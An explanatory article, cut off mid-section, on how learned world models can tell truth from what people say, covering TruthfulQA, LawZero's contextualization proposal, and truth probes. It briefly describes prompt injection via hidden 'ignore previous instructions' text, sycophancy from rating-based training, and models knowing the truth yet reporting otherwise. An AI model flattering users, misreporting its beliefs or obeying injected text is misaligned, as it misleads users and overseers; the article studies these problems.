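# Telling what is true from what people say in learned world models

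## Why text records what people say, not what is true

A learned world model is a computer model, fitted to data, that gives probabilities for things the data do not directly show, such as whether a drug works or whether a bridge will hold. Large language models are the best-known systems that do something like this, and nearly all of their information about the world comes from text. People write to inform, but also to persuade, sell, joke and comfort, and they make mistakes even when they try hard to get things right. Anyone who builds a world model from their writing therefore needs a way to tell what is true from what people wrote.

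The sentence "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth" is true, and would be true whichever body went round the other, because it is about what Ptolemy wrote. This example comes from *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues of work at LawZero, a research organisation whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They argue more generally that even a biased or false statement contains something true, namely that a particular source made it at a particular time. On their account, text shows "what agents chose to say about the world".

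A reader who replaces the first sentence with the second becomes certain of what Ptolemy said but loses any direct assurance about the Sun. The reader must now infer what the Sun does from Ptolemy's sentence and all the other relevant evidence.

### Next-token prediction and imitative falsehoods

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and developers adjust the model's parameters to lower the average penalty over an enormous body of text. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is true.

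Suppose that of every 100 web pages containing the words "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may", 70 continue with "develop arthritis" and 30 with something harmless. (The numbers are invented, and for simplicity each continuation counts as one token.) A model that gives the arthritis continuation a probability of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives it a probability of 0.01 because the claim is false receives 3.23, more than five times as much. These frequencies depend on context. The same opening continues differently in a rheumatology textbook, and a good predictor tracks that too. So the objective rewards predicting the myth where the surrounding text resembles text in which people repeat it, and predicting the correction where people tend to correct it.

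*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls the resulting errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that have high likelihood on the text a model learned from. It contrasts them with ordinary incompetence, such as when OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123. Better learning would fix that error, because nothing in the training text favours the wrong product. GPT-3 also said that cracking your knuckles a lot may cause arthritis, and better learning of the text could make that error more likely.

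To measure this effect, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of them, and a human participant with internet access was truthful on 94%. Larger models in a family generally did worse. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia. Larger models did better on these controls, which suggests that the misconceptions caused the errors, not the phrasing. The 58% does not measure how often the model is truthful in everyday use, because 437 of the questions were chosen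 after discarding candidates that GPT-3 reliably got right, and "No comment" counted as a truthful answer.

Results have changed since 2021. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, an update to the benchmark published in January 2025, judged that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. By then, scores also no longer fell with model size, even among base models, which are trained only to predict the next token. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) traced the reversal through published scores for 63 base models. Across eight small and medium Pythia models, TruthfulQA scores fell as scores on a reasoning test rose (a correlation of −0.99). Among larger models from several other families, the two rose together. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters, depending on the family. TruthfulQA scores showed no such fall at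 any size examined in Phi and Qwen3, which Amin classes as trained on curated data.

The prediction that scale would make imitative falsehoods worse held for a while and then failed. It is less clear why it failed. A larger model may simply be better at recognising questions that invite a correction, which would raise its score whether or not anything inside it distinguishes what is true from what people say.

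Models can also do well on TruthfulQA without reading the questions. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The makers responded with a version that offers one right and one wrong answer, but *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem there. Using only six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, a classifier picks the correct one 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Negation is the most useful feature, because the right answer to a question about a popular myth is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues have released a cleaned subset of 476 questions. TruthfulQA remains the standard test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but a high score on it is now weak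 evidence that a model separates what is true from what people say.

Part of the improvement since 2021 comes from a second stage of training, in which developers use reinforcement learning to push a model toward answers that people rate highly. The TruthfulQA team reports that chat models trained this way score well above base models of equal general ability. They say a good score depends on background knowledge and a "truthful orientation", and they credit the second stage with much of the orientation. But ratings are also expressions of human opinion, and optimising for them can produce sycophancy, which means shifting an answer toward what the listener believes or wants to hear, beyond what the evidence warrants.

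### What a single report is worth

If a report is only evidence, we need a way to measure how strong that evidence is. The usual tool is Bayes' rule, and a small example is enough to introduce its terms.

A mountain spring runs dry on 5% of summer days. That 5% is the prior, the probability a reasoner holds before hearing anything about today. A walker comes down the path and says that the spring is dry. On days when it really is dry, walkers say so 80% of the time; on days when it is running, 4% of them say so anyway, perhaps because they looked in the wrong place. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 0.80 / 0.04 = 20. Bayes' rule then reads:

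posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 19, or a probability of about 51%. This is the posterior, the probability the reasoner should hold after taking the report into account. It is only about even, although the witness is fairly reliable, because dry days are rare. Suppose instead that the speaker sells bottled water at the foot of the path and says "dry" on 80% of days, whether or not the spring is dry. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the posterior stays at 5%. The same report changes the probability in the first case but not in the second, because only the first speaker's report depends on the state of the spring.

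The state of the spring is a latent variable. Nobody in the example observes it, so the reasoner has to infer it from what people do observe. The walker's remark is an observation, and there is no doubt that he made it.

Calibration is a property of probabilities over many cases, so it doesn't rule out error in a single case. A forecaster is calibrated if, of all the claims she puts at 51%, about 51% turn out to be true. If 5% of all claims were true, someone who ignored the evidence and answered "5%" every time would also be calibrated, but her answers wouldn't help anyone tell which claims were true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls its proposed system "honest", meaning that its probabilities are calibrated and not biased by any preference about the consequences of an answer. The paper acknowledges that such a system can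 still be wrong because of a bad prior or too little data.

The example so far took the walkers' error rates as given. Suppose instead that we have only a logbook with one entry a day, and that walkers wrote "dry" in 7.8% of the entries. The rates above would produce that figure (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.078), but so would a spring that is dry on 7.8% of days and walkers who never err, or a spring that never runs dry and walkers who wrongly write "dry" on 7.8% of days. Ten more years of entries would make the 7.8% more precise without showing which explanation is right. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that more data of the same kind could not single out one explanation. Measuring the spring with a flow gauge for a single season would resolve much of the uncertainty.

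A next-token model that predicted only the logbook would do as well as possible by giving "dry" a probability of 7.8%. It could reach that number without estimating the actual state of the water.

### Saying, believing and being so

Ptolemy's sentence gives a model three separate things to estimate: whether he wrote it, whether he believed it, and whether it is true. Any of these can hold without the others. A liar says what he does not believe, and an honest witness can be mistaken. People also leave many of their true beliefs unsaid, so the water seller may know that the spring is running and never mention it.

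Language models sometimes confuse what a person believes with what is true. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points less accurate when X was false than when it was true, and the gap was also large for the group of phrases that includes "was told" and "read online". Much of the time, the models had answered whether X is true instead. An instruction not to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions, so the models were mostly able to answer the question about belief. Nguyen and Salim did not test the closed frontier models, which may do better.

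The same three-way split helps distinguish honesty from accuracy. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) notes that writers on AI commonly equate honesty with saying what one believes. Accuracy is a match between belief and fact. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, which introduces a test of lying in language models called MASK, criticizes developers' claims of "truthfulness" for conflating the two, and reports that models do not necessarily become more honest as they grow. A model that repeats the knuckle myth may be inaccurate, or it may have the right answer in its parameters and produce the popular one. Its output alone is not enough to tell which. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an ordinary language model gives users "what a person would say".

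There are three competing views of the problem. LawZero proposes that developers store human statements as records of who said what, and train a model to infer the truth behind them as a latent variable. This depends on identifiability, meaning whether the records, with a much smaller stock of measurements and proofs, contain enough information to pick out the truth. A second view is that ordinary language models already represent truth internally, as a by-product of predicting text well, and that researchers can read it out. This depends on whether the signal they find tracks what is true or only what people commonly say or believe. The third view comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred about the world. On this view, a model could have an accurate picture of the world and still answer as a human observer would. Its answers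 would match those of a model that reports what it has inferred wherever people can check, so the question is whether any training method can favour the accurate reporter.

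## First view: record who said what, then infer the truth

LawZero wants to train a network on roughly the same text as today's language models, after rewriting each item as a record of who said what. *Safety from Honesty*, a paper Bengio and colleagues released in July 2026, gives the fullest account of the plan. Its main theorem bounds the chance that a training process that takes no account of the effects of its own predictions will produce a dangerous system, but the rest of the plan depends on first rewriting the text this way.

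### How the proposal developed

Bengio sketched the idea of a scientist-like AI on his blog in 2023 and 2024. In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues set it out at length in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, still without the rewriting step at its centre. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. They argued that telling a language model to make only true statements would not be enough, because some people who are told to speak the truth still lie or make mistakes, and a model that imitates people will imitate this too. Their remedy was to treat the truth of a statement as an unobserved cause of people saying it.

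That early design had two parts. A world model would generate theories about causes and effects, each with a probability, and an inference machine would combine the theories to answer questions. The probabilities would apply to events rather than wordings. A language model gives "Montreal will have rain" and "it will rain in Montreal" separate probabilities, neither of which is the chance of rain, although both sentences describe the same event. It also tends to give long sentences lower probabilities than short ones, regardless of whether they are true.

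By October 2025, the plan included "truthified data", with one written form for "X is true" and another for "someone wrote X" (Bengio, 2025, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, slides for a reading group). In a talk the following month, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) called the process of producing this data a truthification pipeline. In the February 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues renamed it contextualization and called the two parts of the system an estimator and a generator. The July paper calls them the Predictor and the Explainer.

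The components' roles changed along with their names. The world model supplied a probability for each theory in the 2025 design, but in the 2026 design the Predictor supplies every probability, and the Explainer only suggests what the Predictor should consider.

### Sorting text into two kinds of record

Bengio and colleagues define a contextualized dataset as one in which every record is visibly either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation, written in factual syntax, gives a directly measured value, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named agent said something, along with the source, venue and time, and may also mark the utterance as a claim about the world. The pipeline files an item as a communication act unless it clearly qualifies as a factual observation.

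This default covers much more than gossip. In his November talk, Bengio grouped claims in scientific papers with tweets. A drug trial could therefore enter the dataset in two forms. The patients' blood pressure readings would be factual observations, while the conclusion that the drug works would be something the authors wrote. A scientific consensus is also treated as something people said, so the system can give most of its probability to the accepted theory and still keep some for a rival.

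The rewriting also makes it possible to apply Bayes' rule when sources disagree. The rule divides by the probability of the data, which is zero if the data contradict themselves. Suppose one web page says that the Earth is flat and another says that it is round. If the dataset took both sentences as true, the posterior would be undefined. The rewritten dataset records only that the first page says "flat" and the second says "round", and both of those can be true.

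One of the two possible filing mistakes is much worse than the other. If the pipeline files a sound measurement as a communication act, the system loses some information, because it must now infer whether the source reported the measurement correctly. If it files a false claim as a factual observation, the ideal posterior gives that claim a probability of exactly 1, and no later evidence can lower it. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend data-quality checks and more abstention where the stakes are high. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he was "pretty sure" a small percentage of errors would make little difference. He also suggested that scientific observations might need their own syntax, since instruments are noisy and experimenters sometimes cheat. A trained network only approximates the ideal posterior, so these errors may well do less damage in practice, but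 that needs testing.

What counts as a verified fact is also less clear than the definition suggests. The paper's own example is "The Earth orbits the Sun". LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account of the design, gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are conclusions that scientists drew from a great many measurements, and neither is itself a measurement, a program's output or a proof. The paper does allow the pipeline's designers to give some scientific statements factual status, so somebody has to choose which ones. Few people would dispute these two, but a designer could also have a more doubtful conclusion treated as certain.

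Contextualization could also make some attacks harder. Attackers sometimes hide the words "ignore previous instructions" in a web page, hoping that a language model reading the page will obey them. In the LawZero design, the system would receive those words as a record that someone wrote them. Bengio and colleagues claim only partial protection, because an attacker could still flood the training data or attack the software that does the sorting.

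### From records to a probability

Bengio and colleagues start by giving each valid statement a "statement-variable", which equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A valid statement describes a determinate property of the world, in ordinary language, mathematics or code. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is valid, although nobody knows yet whether it is true.

The words of the statement serve as the variable's name. In older probabilistic models, a researcher chose the variables and supplied examples of each one. In this approach, anything a person can express has a variable, including statements that nobody has written down. The system therefore has to use what it has learned about language to relate a new statement to familiar ones. Bengio pointed out that language models already do something similar.

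The dataset, written *D*ₙ, is a list of *n* statements that somebody has observed to be true. Most have the form "source S wrote X". The system also needs a prior, *P*₀, which gives probabilities to possible causal models of the world before any data arrive. A causal model here is a program that specifies how each variable depends on others, and the prior would favour shorter programs. Conditioning the prior on the dataset gives the posterior:

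*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* is true | *x* is true, *D*ₙ)

In this formula, *y* is the statement in question and *x* is any extra context the user supplies. For example, a user who asks whether a bridge will hold might add that a 40-tonne lorry is about to cross it.

The network is trained to match the posterior, *P*ₙ. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that equals zero when the network's answers match *P*ₙ on every query and is positive otherwise, but they do not commit to a formula. The posterior is what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the records, which may differ from the truth. If the records leave a murder unsolved, the posterior might give the butler a 40% chance of guilt. A network that answered 99% would incur a penalty even if the butler did it.

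An answer can therefore differ from the truth for two reasons: the network's answer may differ from the posterior, and the posterior may differ from the facts. More computation should narrow only the first gap.

The Predictor is the network that approximates the posterior. It takes a context and a statement and returns a probability, written *Q*(*y* | *x*). In LawZero's example, it returns 0.05 for rain in Montreal on that January day. The Predictor keeps no memory of earlier queries. It could use the same kinds of neural network as current language models, but developers would have to train it from scratch to get the paper's guarantees, because a pre-trained language model has already learned from uncontextualized text.

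Bengio and colleagues argue that this approach loses none of a language model's predictive power. For example, given the opening words of a document, the statement "the next word in this document is 'arthritis'" is either true or false, and its probability is the one a next-token predictor would have returned. Users can therefore still query what a person would write by asking about a communication act, and they can use factual syntax to query whether something is true.

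### How the Explainer helps

Some questions are hard to answer in one step. A mathematician who doubts a conjecture may become confident after seeing a sketch of a proof, because each step is easier to judge than the whole. The Explainer, a second trained component, supplies such intermediate statements, and the Predictor judges them.

Suppose someone asks whether a village will run short of water this week, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the spring is dry". The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.3. It puts the chance of a shortage at 0.9 if the spring is dry and at 0.2 if it is running. (All the numbers are invented.) The combined answer is

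0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

Twenty intermediate statements would have more than a million combinations of true and false, so the system draws a few at random according to the Predictor's probabilities and averages the results.

If the Predictor directly assigns the shortage a probability of 0.60, that contradicts the 0.41 implied by its other probabilities. Training is supposed to remove such contradictions. A perfectly consistent Predictor would reach the same total whatever statement the Explainer proposed, because the branches would always add up to its original probability. A real network will not be perfectly consistent, so a statement can make its estimate better or worse, depending on how well the statement is chosen.

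The Explainer plays no part in judging whether its own proposals are true. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to a proof system in which a powerful but untrusted prover offers arguments and a more limited, trusted verifier checks them. They say an occasional self-serving argument from the generator does little harm as long as the estimator assesses it neutrally.

### Why every claim brings its own truth along

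Factual observations are plentiful in mathematics and computing but scarce almost everywhere else. Historians and psychologists work mostly with what people said, and so would the system. It might learn to use factual syntax for programs and theorems but never learn to use it for questions about politics.

Requirement 4.6 of the July paper addresses this problem. When a query includes a communication act that asserts *x*, the Explainer must include "*x* is true" among its proposed explanations. It may add others, such as the speaker's beliefs or motives. The Predictor must then assign a probability to *x* itself, even if the dataset contains no direct observation of *x*.

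A small latent-variable model of the spring shows how this produces a training signal. In the earlier example, the spring is dry on 5% of days, and walkers report "dry" on 80% of dry days and 4% of other days. The model therefore gives a report of "dry" a probability of 0.078, and the penalty when the report occurs is 2.55. If the model raises the probability that the spring is dry from 0.05 to 0.10, the probability of the report rises to 0.116 and the penalty falls to 2.15. Training on the walker's report therefore raises the model's probability that the spring is dry, although nobody measured the water. The prior and the other records counteract this increase, and training with an objective that meets the paper's requirement settles at the posterior.

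The water seller's remark does not change the model's belief about the spring, because his report is equally probable whatever the model believes. The strength of the signal depends on how closely a source's words follow the facts.

Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training on observed statements would not supply these signals. In the October slides, Bengio wrote that one of the main benefits of latent variables is extra training signal for claims that are rarely or never observed.

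The example takes the walkers' reliability as given, but a real system has to learn it too, which brings back the problem of identifiability. Requirement 4.6 ensures that the Predictor has a probability for the truth of every claim, but it doesn't ensure that the data can determine that probability. Bengio and colleagues also assume, without proof, that facts about the world will explain most of what people say better than facts about other utterances do.

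When 80,000 Hours asked whether the system could learn without any verified facts, Bengio said no. Theorems and program outputs are needed to teach the network what factual syntax is for, rather than to inform it about people, so that users can later ask about people in the same syntax. He expects that where this transfer fails, the Predictor will return probabilities far from 0 and 1, which would be a fairly harmless way to fail.

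Bengio was less sure that the words would keep their meaning. When asked at the November talk which part of the plan might be hardest, he said the meaning of a latent variable might somehow drift. He had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested testing whether the meaning of the system's statements matches an ordinary language model's interpretation of them.

### One record from start to finish

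The July paper illustrates contextualization with a claim from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ that "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²". The claim is meant to replace gravity as the explanation for why things fall. If the ground accelerates upward, it will catch up with a dropped ball, and the ball will seem to fall.

In 2025, the Flat Earth Society FAQ stated that the Earth is accelerating upward. The pipeline records this as a communication act because the sentence is neither a measurement nor a proof. The record becomes a statement-variable with the value 1, while the claim itself has a separate variable whose value nobody has observed. Because the recorded statement asserts the claim, the Explainer must propose "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" as one explanation of the record. It might also propose that the society's members share a mistaken belief.

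The Predictor then has to weigh the claim against everything else in the dataset. The record is weak evidence, since a flat-Earth society would probably publish such a claim whether or not it was true. Dropping a ball doesn't settle the question either, because a ball released above an accelerating floor behaves just like one that falls under gravity. But sensitive instruments measure an acceleration of about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 m/s² at the poles, and a flat Earth that accelerated as one piece would give the same reading everywhere. Suppose such readings are 10,000 times more probable if the claim is false. Even a reasoner who began at 50% would then end up near 0.01%. A defender could add another force that varies with latitude, but the prior gives longer descriptions lower probability, so each such addition makes the theory less probable.

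After training, the system should return a number near 1 when asked whether the society made the statement, and a number near 0 when asked whether the Earth is accelerating upward. Bengio and colleagues expect the second answer because the claim does not fit most of the data. The source and date in each record also let the system learn how much to trust the society on other subjects.

### When the Predictor may be confident

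No trained network will match the posterior exactly, and Bengio and colleagues consider the mismatch especially dangerous when the Predictor is nearly certain of something without enough evidence. They call avoiding this error epistemic caution, and they define it with a tolerance, ρ, between 0 and 1. The Predictor fails on a query if its answer lies within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior lies more than ρ away from that same end.

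With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it answers above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. Some cases:

| Predictor's answer | Posterior | Failure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.85 | Yes | Nearly certain without enough evidence |
| 0.03 | 0.15 | Yes | Nearly rules out a real possibility |
| 0.97 | 0.92 | No | Slightly too high, but the evidence is also strong |
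| 0.80 | 0.40 | No | Badly wrong, but not nearly certain |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | No | Misses what the evidence shows |

A series of Predictors, each trained with more computation than the last, is epistemically cautious if the share of failing queries shrinks toward zero for every choice of ρ. The last row of the table shows that caution alone guarantees little, since a Predictor that answered 0.50 to everything would never fail. In his talk, Bengio accepted that the system may contain information that its answers leave out, but said that people can trust it when it is confident. He considers this enough for a system that vets dangerous actions, because its operators can refuse any action it is unsure about.

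The standard of comparison is again the posterior. If misleading records lead the ideal reasoner to assign probability 0.99 to a falsehood, a Predictor that also answers 0.99 has not failed by this standard. The guarantee covers the overall share of failures, so the Predictor may still be badly overconfident on some rare queries. This matters if someone goes looking for them, and deliberately hostile queries are outside the paper's scope.

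The paper's proof that the Predictor becomes cautious is short and depends almost entirely on one assumption. Every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2 between the Predictor and the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the Predictor comes arbitrarily close to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of users' queries, so failures must become rare too. The proof does not address the harder question of whether a large network trained on real text would satisfy this assumption.

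Most questions about risk have no certain answer even in principle, so this view applies its rule about near-certainty to statements about the probability of harm. "The posterior probability of harm from this action is below 5%" is either true or false once the prior and the data are fixed, even if it is unsettled whether the action will cause harm. If tests show that the Predictor is almost always within one percentage point of the posterior, an operator who wants to allow only actions with a risk below 5% can require an answer below 4%. Such tests would be hard to carry out, because nobody can compute the exact posterior for a problem of this size.

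### Claims that may be neither true nor false

"Hello!" is not true or false, and "Red is the best color" may not be either. Some philosophers, known as non-cognitivists, think the same of moral judgements such as "torture is wrong", because they hold that these express attitudes and do not describe anything. If the makers of a dataset had to label each sentence as true or false, they would have to take sides in this debate.

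Contextualization avoids this problem by storing a record of who said what. The claim that Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" is true or false in the ordinary way, and so is the claim that someone called torture wrong. Bengio and colleagues note that people with opposite views about morality can agree on such records.

One of the paper's examples goes further and turns the remark about red into the statement that the speaker prefers red to other colours. A person can call red the best colour to please a friend, so the preference is an inference from the remark rather than something anyone observed. Under the paper's own definition, only the remark belongs in the dataset.

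Requirement 4.6 raises the philosophical question again. If the pipeline marks "torture is wrong" as a claim, the Explainer must propose that torture is wrong as an explanation, and the Predictor must give it a probability. If the pipeline treats the sentence as an expression of attitude, there is no variable for whether torture is wrong. A person or a program therefore still has to decide which sentences make claims. According to the paper, its accuracy argument covers only statements with a definite truth value, and the system has no guarantee of reaching moral truth even if there is such a thing.

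### What LawZero has specified and what it has built

The July paper describes what a contextualization system would have to do but gives no finished algorithm. Someone still has to write software that can work out who is speaking in each passage of a very large body of text, separate claims from jokes and greetings, and recognise the few items that deserve factual syntax. The software would also have to handle quotations inside quotations, anonymous posts and copied articles. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested that existing language models could do much of the labelling with some human oversight, starting with facts that almost nobody disputes, and Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan.

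The accuracy results describe what happens as data and computation grow without limit, so they don't establish how accurate a Predictor of a given size would be after a given amount of training. They also hold only if the prior allows the true causal model of the world and the data keep revealing more about that model as the dataset grows. Bengio and colleagues use the words "theorem" and "proposition" only for formal results, and they label as assumptions both the explanatory role of factual variables and the network's understanding of statements as intended. They propose ways to test these two assumptions, such as asking about the same claim in both syntaxes, rewording or translating a question to see whether the answer changes, and checking that the Predictor does not accept both a statement and its opposite. The paper is theoretical and reports no such tests.

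LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

Before the paper came out, Bengio described two kinds of planned experiment to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch on contextualized data and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. In the other, it would continue training a larger existing model with the new objective and data. The second approach is much cheaper and should produce a more capable system, but it loses the mathematical guarantees. Bengio hopes honesty will improve steadily during this extra training, with no loss of ability.

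That comparison was already difficult because LawZero's researchers had found that most open-weight models did worse on standard benchmarks after even a little further training of any kind. Bengio says these models had probably been fitted too closely to the benchmarks. If so, a drop in scores after training on contextualized data would not show that the new method had made a model less capable, and LawZero would need another way to measure ability.

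## Second view: ordinary language models already represent truth, and it can be read out

Supporters of the second view think LawZero's rewriting and retraining may be unnecessary. A model predicts text better if it can tell which writers get things right, so ordinary training may already have taught it to separate truth from falsehood. Researchers would then only need to find that distinction inside the network.

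### Grouping writers by reliability

A language model's training text might include both a statement by the US Centers for Disease Control that COVID vaccines are safe and a claim on the conspiracy site InfoWars that they can trigger cancer. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) ask how a model could learn from both and still tell which is true. Copying the best source would not be enough, because no single source is right about everything.

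Their answer, the persona hypothesis, is that reliable sources resemble one another. They agree on many facts and often share a formal style, so a model can group them into a "truthful persona". The model can infer from a few sentences what kind of writer produced them and predict what that writer would say next, even on an unfamiliar subject.

Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early open chat model. They used a simple classifier to predict whether Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully, based on the network's internal activity as it read the question and before it produced any answer. The classifier's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%, better than chance but far from reliable. They then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to 80% of the questions. On the other 20%, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%.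 Training on untruthful answers instead lowered it to 10%. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help a model answer questions about the climate, so the training seems to have changed something more general.

Some of the gain may come from the test's format, since "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, though untruthful training cut it to 31%.

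The hypothesis also predicts that this should work only if the training text contains such groups. Joshi and colleagues tested this by training small models on equations written by invented agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so "3 op 2" might equal 5 under the true one (addition) and 1 under the false one (subtraction). In one version of the data, some agents used the true meaning of nearly every operator and others nearly always used the false one. The model then predicted true answers for a truthful agent even with an operator that agent had never used in the training data. In another version, each agent was right about a different set of operators, and the model predicted false answers for the most truthful agent because the most similar agent in the data was wrong about the new operator.

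In the version with a truthful persona, the model represented both answers internally, whichever agent it was imitating. Classifiers recovered the true answer at least 91% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time. This is encouraging for the second view because it means a network can contain the right answer while producing the wrong one. Joshi and colleagues caution that the features shared by truthful writers might be superficial, in which case the model would have learned a style rather than truth.

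### A toy world with one hidden truth bit

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed style altogether. Each training example in their toy world has the form *x y x′ y′*, where *x* and *x′* are subjects and *y* and *y′* are attributes, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". For each example, the generator draws a bit, *T*, that is not included in the example. With probability ρ, *T* is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise *T* is 0, and the generator picks both attributes at random from a list of size |*A*|.

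A model that has memorized the facts can work out *T* from the first pair. If it reads "capital of France, Rome", *T* must be 0, and the next attribute will be random too. The benefit of knowing this is easy to calculate. With *T* known, the model pays no penalty on true examples and log |*A*| on false ones, an average of (1 − ρ) log |*A*|. Without *T*, it has to hedge, giving the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spreading the rest over the list. For a long list, its average penalty is then higher by

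*H*₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The saving is 1 bit per example if half the examples are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are. Next-token training therefore pushes the model to infer *T*, even though no example is labelled true or false.

A small network trained on 512 subjects, with 99% of examples true, memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that point it confidently predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first one. Its internal states for true and false examples separated only after about 7,500 batches, and it became less confident after falsehoods at roughly the same time. Ravfogel and colleagues trace this to a comparison between the attribute the network has memorized and the one in its input. When the two match, they largely cancel, and a later step turns the smaller remainder into a more confident prediction.

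The incentive exists only if falsehoods cluster in real text too. Annotators marked 2.1% of the events in 2,913 news articles as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because the labels record whether an event happened, not whether the article was accurate, and an accurate article may well report that a strike did not take place.

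### When the falsehoods are consistent

In the toy world, random errors scatter across different wrong answers, so the true attribute is always the one that appears most often with its subject. But people who believe a popular myth all give the same wrong answer, so it can appear more often than the true one.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability and spread the rest over all the errors the generator could have made. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%, while smaller models did not favor it. When a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem, the correct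 solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. The false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings get more probability, so this small shortfall below 50% doesn't mean the models favored the false rule.

The models also slightly favoured the truth over one other false rule, with the 86-million-parameter model giving the correct solution 55.6% of the probability, so consistency is not the whole explanation. These corpora also contained no other evidence about which rule was right, whereas ordinary text includes measurements and consequences that count against a false theory. Still, the experiment suggests that next-token training favours truth over scattered mistakes much more readily than over a consistent falsehood.

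### Linear probes

As a language model reads a statement, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(θ · φ + *b*)

Here φ is the list of activations, θ the list of weights, *b* a constant and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit θ and *b* to statements they have labelled true or false. If the probe then works on new statements, they call θ a truth direction.

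Ravfogel and colleagues fitted such a probe to Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and the probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy. They also found that the model gave the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations from the average for false statements toward the average for true ones tended to raise that probability. So the direction affects the model's answers as well as correlating with truth, at least for simple facts such as which language someone speaks.

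The difficulty is the labels. People can provide them for capitals and languages, but the most useful probe would answer questions that people can't.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find the truth direction without labels. They reasoned that truth is logically consistent, so exactly one of a statement and its negation must be true.

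Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻). It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. It then looks for a probe that minimizes the average, over all pairs, of

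[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term penalizes probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

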